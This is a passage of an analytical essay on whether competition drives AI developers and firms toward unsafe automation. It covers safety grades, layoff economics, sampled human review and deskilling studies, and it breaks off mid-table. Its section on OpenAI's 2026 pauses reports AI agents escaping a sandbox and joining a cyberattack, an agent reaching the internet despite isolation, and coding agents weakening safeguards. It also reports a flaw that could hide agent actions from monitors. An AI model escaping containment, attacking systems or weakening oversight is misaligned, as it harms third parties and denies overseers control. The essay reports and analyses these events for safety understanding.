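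But a binding promise was meant to hold even when it became hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew it before the feared situation had occurred, and rivals will remember that when deciding how far to trust the next promise. The defence also depends on the assumption that a lone pause achieves little. Formal models give different results on how much rivals would slow down in response, and no frontier developer has paused long enough to test this.

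### Grades for the whole industry

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development, had independent experts grade the safety practices of eight AI companies on 35 indicators for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people.

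A race to the bottom could explain the low grades at every company, but so could the possibility that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. The differences between companies are more informative. All eight face fierce competition, yet some take much more care than others, so competition leaves a developer some choice. The most careful companies also haven't obviously suffered for it. Anthropic had the highest score in the index, and its revenue exceeded OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. High scores and commercial success may go together partly because successful companies can afford more safety staff, and the experts can grade only what companies disclose.

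### Safeguards kept at a cost

Developers have repeatedly given up commercial advantage for precautions that a pure race would have eliminated. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This probably lost the company an early lead. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had begun offering Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The restraint ended when rivals caught up, as would be expected if competition erodes precautions.

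The safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 have lasted longer. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers reported that an early version required about 24% more computing. Anthropic says that it introduced these protections alone and at reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. It doubts that the same will hold for the stricter safeguards that more dangerous models would need.

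Companies have also limited who can use certain models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first. OpenAI placed similar limits on its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would initially be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned other users that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Interruptions like these annoy customers, which benefits OpenAI's rivals. But restricting access also has some commercial appeal, since the selected organizations are valuable customers and the publicity makes the product seem powerful.

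Competing companies can also copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The principles behind these frameworks have since informed laws in California and New York and a European code of practice. It is uncertain how much Anthropic's example contributed, because governments were also asking for such policies by then. Exceptions that apply when rivals are careless also spread through the frameworks, so imitation did not only raise standards.

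### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, the company with the most criticized testing schedule, also took the most expensive precaution on record. In July 2026 thousands of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing models, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July. It was also finding signs that Astra, then in development, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

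OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while collecting evidence from smaller ones. It also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

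Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's delay of Astra may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. The delay came at an awkward time for the company. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and OpenAI's investors were disappointed. OpenAI stopped training despite this pressure, so competition had not left it without a choice.

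The pause is weaker evidence against the race argument than its cost suggests. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so pausing protected OpenAI from lawsuits and further embarrassment and also protected the public. The 2023 argument is most worrying for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone or that outsiders cannot trace. The pause was also short. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

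Liu quotes online commenters who doubted the official reason for the pause. Some called the pause fashionable marketing, and others suspected that laboratories might start citing safety when a training run performed badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is really for safety. But the attack on Hugging Face was real, and the technical changes would be a lot of work just to hide a disappointing model.

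The original failure was partly due to missing safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left its usual protections off during the test in which the agents escaped. Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models lacked their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies in separate tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI that models inside the laboratories often run without such protections. Haste may be one reason, but Chan did not tie the practice to competition. Testing would justify turning off a model's refusals, because a model that refuses dangerous requests cannot show testers how dangerous it is, but it would not justify turning off the monitoring.

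OpenAI's improvements did not hold for long. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company again halted training of its most advanced models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations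 had not verified this.

Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). That same week, Kahn (2026) reported safety experts' fears that a method OpenAI had used to make Astra more efficient could make the reasoning of future agents harder to monitor. OpenAI accepted this design, which may make the next danger harder to detect, in the same summer that it halted its largest training run over a danger that had already embarrassed it. Competition is a plausible motive for the design, since efficiency makes a model cheaper to run and easier to sell, but that motive is only inferred.

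## Why firms hand work and then decisions to AI

Only a handful of companies are racing to develop AI, but the corporate race argument also covers every firm that buys their products. For these firms, replacing employees with AI and letting AI make decisions are separate steps with different causes. A bank could cut half its staff and still have people approve every loan, or it could keep all its staff and let software approve the loans. The 2023 paper treats the second step as if it followed from the first, with firms replacing their employees with AI and later finding that AI is running the economy.

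### What the looms explain

The 2023 paper compares a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that keeps its hand looms. Power looms wove cloth more cheaply, so mills that used them could charge less, and few customers would pay extra for hand-woven cloth that looked much the same. The comparison fits any work that AI does as well as a person for less money, as long as customers don't mind who does it.

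However, the owner of a power loom still decided what to weave, what to charge and when to stop the machines. The looms explain why firms replace workers, but not why an owner would give up those decisions. Mills also kept hiring weavers for decades, even though each one produced far more than before, because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities.

### The layoff trap

A mill owner who dismissed his weavers lost few customers, because the weavers had bought only a tiny part of his cloth. If every employer dismisses workers at once, the lost customers matter. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask whether firms that foresee this would stop dismissing workers.

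In the model, several identical firms sell to the same market and decide at the same time how much of their work to automate. AI does each task for less than a worker's wage, but each further task is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend part of their wages on the firms' products, while owners spend nothing on them in the basic version. Laid-off workers recover only part of their lost income. Every firm knows all of this when it decides.

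Suppose there are five firms. Automating a task saves a firm 3, but the worker it replaces stops spending 10, which costs each of the five firms 2 in sales. The firm that automated gains 1, the other four lose 8 in total, and the five together lose 7.

Now suppose all five firms automate one task each. Each firm saves 3 but loses 2 for every task automated, including its own, so it ends up 7 worse off. A firm that holds back while the other four automate saves nothing and loses 8. Whatever the others do, a firm is 1 better off if it automates, so the firms face the same prisoner's dilemma as the pizza shops.

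More competitors make the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. A monopolist would lose the full 10 per task, so it would keep the worker. With three firms, each would lose 3.33 per task, which is still more than the saving, so none would automate. With four, each would lose 2.50, which is less than the saving, so all would automate.

In the full model, s is the saving per automated task, ℓ is the spending lost when a task is automated, N is the number of firms, and k is the rate at which further tasks become harder to automate. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its work, while the share that would maximize the firms' joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. If both shares lie between 0 and 1, the first exceeds the second by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. This excess is zero for a monopolist and approaches ℓ/k as the number of firms grows.

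More productive AI widens the excess. If an AI system also produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating faster. Because they all do so, no firm's market share changes.

### Why only a tax works in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. The five-firm example shows why most of them fail:

| Policy | Effect in the five-firm example | Does it remove the excess? |
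|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Every firm sells more whether or not it automates, so automating still gains it 1 | No |
| Tax on profits | A 50% tax cuts the gain from 1 to 0.5, which is still a gain | No |
| Voluntary agreement | A firm that breaks the agreement gains 1 | No |
| Profit shares for workers | Workers spend some of the profits with the firms, so each firm feels more of the loss it causes | Partly |
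| Retraining | If new jobs replace half the lost spending, the group loses 2 per task instead of 7 | Partly |
| Tax of 8 per automated task | The firm saves 3, loses 2 in sales and pays 8, so it keeps the worker | Yes |

The automation tax works by charging a firm for the 8 that it takes from its rivals. Any tax above 1 would stop automation in this example, but the exact amount matters when some tasks save more than others. With a tax of 8, a firm would still automate a task that saved it 11, and it should, because the group would be better off by 1.

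The "only a tax" claim covers only these six policies. A legal limit on automation would also work in the model if the regulator knew where to set it. Either policy would require officials to measure what share of its work each firm had automated, and a country acting alone could drive the work abroad, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge.

### Where the missing money goes

If a worker spends 10 less after AI replaces her, she must have earned at least 10. If replacing her saves the firm only 3, the firm must pay at least 7 for the AI. In the model, that money leaves the economy. In a real economy, the AI's supplier pays engineers, builders and power companies, who spend the money in turn, though perhaps not at these five firms. Total spending falls only if the people who end up with the money spend less of it than she did.

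The paper's own illustrative numbers give a milder result than the five-firm example. AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of what they lose. At a wage of 10, automating a task saves 7 and cuts spending on the industry's products by 3.5, so the firms as a group gain from automating the easier tasks. With a very large number of competitors, they would automate twice as much as is best for their joint profit, which would be wasteful but far from ruinous.

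The outcome depends most on what happens to the laid-off workers. If they found better-paid jobs, automation would add to demand, and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this will happen, because workers who lost their jobs in the past earned much less for a long time afterward. Their accounting also leaves out a benefit to anyone who still has an income. In the basic model, firms produce as much as before and prices fall along with spending, so that income buys more.

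The paper describes the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way. A sign of the crisis would be falling profits in industries where many competing firms are laying people off, but according to the paper, layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to cause that.

The model supports the claim that competition can push firms to automate more than they would jointly choose, but it gives less support to the claim that a firm must automate to survive. In the five-firm example, if only one firm holds back, it loses 8 while each of its four rivals loses 5. It might survive that disadvantage for years.

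### Jobs so far

Some companies have made large job cuts and attributed them to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which laid off nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary and that most companies would conclude the same within a year. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers. These statements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because investors would rather hear that a company has adopted AI than that it hired too many people.

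National figures show much less. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, summarizes several assessments. In June 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. In August a Stanford study of payroll records found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 lagged in occupations exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers did not claim that AI had caused the gap, but firms that automate by leaving vacancies unfilled would produce this pattern without announcing layoffs.

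Call centres should show the effect early, because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters measured since 2009, only the latest eight had lower employment than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs closely followed other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing.

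AI is a plausible cause, because a general slump would also have affected other office work. Only 10.8% of the workers who changed jobs moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. This matches the assumption in the layoff model that workers recover only part of their lost income.

But the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, is still hiring. According to The Straits Times, its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Both sets of figures can be right, because the Philippine figures cover more than call centres and end earlier. The worldwide decline also began in rich countries, whose companies may be sending more of their remaining calls abroad. AI might help them do so. Fortune (2026) reports that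 an early AI tool for translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks easier communication is now making labour easier to trade too.

AI also helps the workers who stay. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which support staff resolved 15% more problems per hour with AI assistance. A call centre could then handle the same number of calls with 13% fewer people, though it would need as many as before if cheaper service attracted enough new business. The Philippine industry seems to expect something in between, since it has cut its 2028 best-case target for the whole outsourcing sector from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, which is still above the 1.9 million of 2025.

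These figures show that replacement has begun in some occupations, but they don't compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that refused it, so they can't show that firms lost business by keeping their staff.

### Research inside the AI companies

Replacement has gone furthest in the companies that build AI, though there it mostly takes over tasks rather than jobs. On 18 November 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how much of its research its AI agents now do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help:

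| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from improvements in the agents. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

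Use of the agents also grew quickly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, although a switch to more expensive models explains some of the increase. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep these agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the same researchers complained about the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop".

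Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure, so Anthropic was partly relying on the model to judge its own role.

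According to The Rundown AI's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic had most of the most informative evidence removed from the published version to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivalry therefore limited what the public could learn about how fast AI companies are automating their work.

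### From doing the work to deciding

So far, people still make the largest decisions at these companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents wrote. A company can therefore automate much of its work without letting AI set its direction.

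Smaller decisions are harder to keep, because there are so many of them. The corporate race argument implies a feedback loop:

1. AI makes decisions faster than people can check them.
2. Review becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the process.
3. The firm checks only a sample.
4. Rivals do the same to match its speed and costs.
5. The whole market speeds up, and review falls behind again.

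Imagine an online shop whose AI decides 4,000 refund claims a day. If a person needs six minutes to review a claim, reviewing them all takes 400 hours a day, or 50 people working eight hours each. Reviewing 2% takes one person. A shop that reviews every claim therefore pays 49 more salaries than a competitor that reviews 2%, and its customers wait longer. If claims double to 8,000 a day, the competitor's one reviewer can check only 1% of them, even though nobody decided to review a smaller share.

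A sample is good at measuring common errors. If the AI gets one claim in 100 wrong, it makes 40 mistakes a day, and a reviewer who checks 2% of claims finds about four in a working week, which is enough to show that something is wrong. Rare errors are much harder to catch. If one claim in 10,000 goes badly wrong, for example because the AI hands a customer's data to a fraudster, this happens every two or three days. The same sample would catch it about once in 125 days, after around 50 cases. Sampling therefore suits decisions whose errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, but it is dangerous when a single error could be a disaster.

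A sensible shop would choose its sample deliberately, for example by having a person check every claim above a certain amount or using a second AI to pick out the suspicious ones. Anthropic uses AI to check its own agents in this way, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news summary. An automatic monitor checked actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent went to a person.

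Using one AI to choose which of another AI's transcripts people review is probably much safer than having a person read 50 at random, but it means that people see only what the first AI selects. If both systems miss the same kind of problem, nobody will review the transcripts where it occurs. This is also a more consequential kind of delegation, because the company has let AI decide when a human should decide.

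Steps 1 to 3 of the loop don't require competition, since a monopolist would save the same 49 salaries. Competition matters in steps 4 and 5, and only where being faster or cheaper wins customers. A furniture shop gains little by settling refunds in a second instead of an hour, but in financial trading a one-second delay can be far too long.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes, briefly erasing nearly a trillion dollars of market value, and then mostly recovered. A joint report by the two federal market regulators described how trading programs had made an ordinary decline much worse.

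An investment company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the share prices of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

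No person could have reviewed those trades one at a time, so a firm that insisted on human approval for each one would have had to leave the market. High-speed trading therefore fits the feedback loop better than almost any other business. When prices moved too far, people at many firms paused their systems or withdrew from trading, which protected the firms but left even fewer buyers.

The exchange's computers stopped the fall in the futures market by automatically pausing trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. People had lost control of individual trades but could still control the system, because they could write the rules in advance, stop all trading and undo some of the damage. A loop is much more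 dangerous where no one has the authority to stop every participant at once, or where the harm cannot be undone.

### Reviewers who stop checking

Even when a firm keeps human reviewers, they may accept a machine's advice without checking it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a 2023 experiment, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to under 50%.

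A firm could therefore employ all 50 reviewers and still have the AI making most of the decisions. The number of reviewers is a poor measure of who decides. Better measures would be how often they overrule the AI and whether they were right to.

Better AI makes this harder to fix. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to supervise an AI becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose that the effort of checking a decision properly is worth $1 to a reviewer, and that the firm pays a bonus for each error found. The bonus must be $100 to make the effort worthwhile if one decision in 100 is wrong, and $10,000 if one in 10,000 is wrong.

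Some workplaces address the problem by planting errors. Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans, so that screeners regularly have something to find and managers can see who misses it. A company could plant bad decisions in its reviewers' queue. That costs money, and it works only for the kinds of error that someone has thought of.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which the company Nolla Health uses an AI to prescribe acne medicine to new patients, with less human review at each stage. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the prescriptions after the AI has issued them. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

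This follows the sequence Hendrycks predicted in 2023, in which overseers check an AI's output carefully at first, then relax after a period without trouble. Cost is an obvious reason. A subscription starts at $4.99 a month, which would probably buy at most a few minutes of a doctor's time.

The pilot's early stages can't rule out low rates of harm. If 100 patients in a row come to no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. That may be acceptable in this pilot, because the AI can prescribe only medicines that patients apply to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It would be far too high for a heart drug. The danger is in copying the same thresholds for riskier medicines because they worked for acne.

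Nolla and the state agreed on the pilot's stages beforehand, whereas in the feedback loop firms drop checks to keep up with rivals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the arrangement to twelve months unless the parties extend it. The regulator can easily return the work to doctors by letting the permission lapse, as long as there are still doctors to take the patients. That advantage could disappear if other states compete to attract such companies by offering looser terms.

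### What could break the loop

*Liability* makes a firm pay for the errors its reviewers miss. The Utah agreement expressly disclaims state endorsement of Nolla's use of AI, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek any remedy under the laws it does not waive. In the refund example, the shop saves 49 salaries by sampling. If each missed case of fraud cost it more than a few months of one reviewer's pay, checking a larger share would soon be cheaper. Liability works best when victims can prove who harmed them, and it does little about harms spread thinly over many people, such as the gradual loss of skill in a profession.

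Unreliable systems force people to stay involved. OpenAI reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully in the first half of 2026 needed at least one human intervention. Output that looks finished can also create work. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can find such errors because a proof contains everything needed to check it, which is rarely true of a business decision. The constraint that unreliability places on firms also weakens as models improve, and automation bias means that some firms will stop checking their systems' work before those systems are reliable enough.

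Adoption may be slow. Factories took about forty years to switch from steam power to electric motors, partly because they had to rearrange their buildings to benefit. Firms that want AI to make decisions may similarly have to rewrite their procedures, contracts and computer systems. AI companies are an exception. They adopt AI quickly and increasingly use it to improve their own AI, so their effect could be disproportionate to their size.

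Customers who want to deal with a person can make delegation unprofitable. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive said that cutting costs had reduced quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Some experts told Fortune they expect AI's weaknesses to keep call centres in business. But customers don't see internal decisions, such as how a company chooses suppliers or screens job applicants, and they may give up their preference for people if AI is much cheaper.

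Finally, owners have their own reasons to stay in control. A company that lets AI spend its money can lose that money, and matching a competitor's speed does not make up for a system that works against its owner. EconoTimes reports that in 2026 two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Owners have the most reason to control large, visible decisions such as mergers and budgets, which may be why companies have kept those. They have much less reason to control the thousands of small decisions, because too little is at stake in each to justify six minutes of a person's time.

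## Loss of skill and dependence on AI

An online shop that regrets letting AI decide its refunds can hire reviewers again if people still know how to review a claim. According to the last steps of the corporate race argument, people will eventually lose that skill. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside expected people to become dependent on AI gradually, through convenience, rather than lose control in a coup.

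The 2023 paper gives two objections to this outcome, enfeeblement: people in such a state are not flourishing, and they are no longer in control. Either could be true without the other, since people may be content after losing control of the systems that feed them, or miserable while still in full control.

### What people, companies and societies can lose

Suppose that software takes over the dosing of chemicals at a waterworks. An engineer who no longer calculates doses may forget how, but the plant is safe as long as a colleague can do it. The company loses *working knowledge* when its longest-serving engineer retires and nobody else knows that one of the old pumps delivers less than its gauge shows. Employees pass on such knowledge through habits and conversations as much as through manuals, so a company can lose it even if everyone who remains is as skilled as before. A society loses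 the ability to govern its own water supply when nobody in it can judge whether the software works well, run the plants without it, or teach others to do so.

Individuals often lose skills without harm to society. Most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food or repair a boiler, but they can pay someone who can. Enfeeblement would mean that the specialists were gone too and only machines had the knowledge. Finding that some people have lost a skill is therefore weak evidence of harm to society unless the loss is widespread and somebody will need the skill.

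People can also lack a skill because they never learned it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a decline in a clinician's existing competence caused by less independent practice. This definition excludes a trainee who has relied on AI from the first day and never learned the skill, and her employer will see no decline in her performance. But when the older staff retire, the employer will still be left without people who have the skill.

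### From "The Machine Stops" to enfeeblement

The idea is older than AI. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air and conversation. Each of its attendants knows his own duties, but nobody understands the whole Machine. When it starts to fail, the faults persist because the repair apparatus is failing too, and people complain and then get used to them. Finally the Machine stops and they die, though a few outcasts survive on the surface. The story has no competing companies; comfort alone makes people dependent, as convenience does in step 7 of the 2023 argument.

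The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the idea a firmer basis in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper that *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes as an account of how machines built to improve a human ability can reduce it. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something goes wrong. Those moments are the hardest, so operators need more skill than before, but they get less practice. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, which gave them the skills to step in. Their successors would never acquire those skills, so an automated system may look safest in its early years.

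The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the general danger "enfeeblement" in *Human Compatible* (2019), which also discusses Forster's story. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years on teaching and learning to keep civilization going. They had to, because a book can store knowledge but cannot act on it. Once machines can do both, each generation could decide that learning is no longer worth the effort. Russell thought the remedy was probably cultural rather than technical.

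### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 gave faulty readings over the Atlantic, and the automatic system handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* attributes the crash partly to pilots losing skills because of automation. However, the accident report it quotes lists a narrower cause, the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude, so the crew may never have learned that skill in the first place.

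Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to Inside Science, they varied the level of automation and introduced failures while testers graded the flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight did worse at these mental tasks, so the loss of skill may depend on what a person does while the machine is working.

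*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand and reported that even fine-motor skill erodes. This result is harder to dismiss than one from 16 people, but long-haul pilots' lack of practice could be due to either their heavy use of automation or the fact that they make only a few flights a month.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

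The best-known evidence on AI and loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it in some examinations but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5; summarized in Zhou,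 *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025).

The study was observational, and something else may have changed over those six months. The two groups of patients differed somewhat, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after, though these numbers are too small to conclude much from.

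A review published in October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after working with AI in only one study, the Polish one. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

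| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be temporary, because Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI in their other examinations. If so, the effect was closer to a lapse of attention than to a loss of skill, since the doctors recovered once they had to work without AI.

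The trial also has weaknesses. Its inexperienced doctors would have been improving anyway, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. Given the uncertainty in their results, both are consistent with a fall in experienced doctors' detection rate from 28% to about 24%, although they counted different growths.

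### Students and programmers

Experiments on learning provide stronger evidence because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up roughly 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

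One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used "GPT Base", which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI. A third used "GPT Tutor", which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that these pupils did 127% better in practice and about as well as the textbook group in the exam. The tutor version avoided most of the harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. Pupils with AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so they had little reason to change their habits.

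Adults at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 4.15 points lower on average on a 27-point quiz that everyone then took without AI. The gap was widest in debugging, the skill people most need to supervise code written by AI.

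The programmers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it only conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% to 86%. Those who let it write or repair everything averaged 24% to 39%. These averages come from groups of two to seven people who chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have been more curious. The experiment lasted only about an hour. Newer tools that carry out whole tasks by themselves require less thought than the 2024 chatbot in this study, so their users might learn even less.

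*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on whether AI also makes people give up sooner. The 1,222 participants solved problems with or without an AI assistant for most of a session of about 15 minutes. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

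| Final problems | Solved after AI | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
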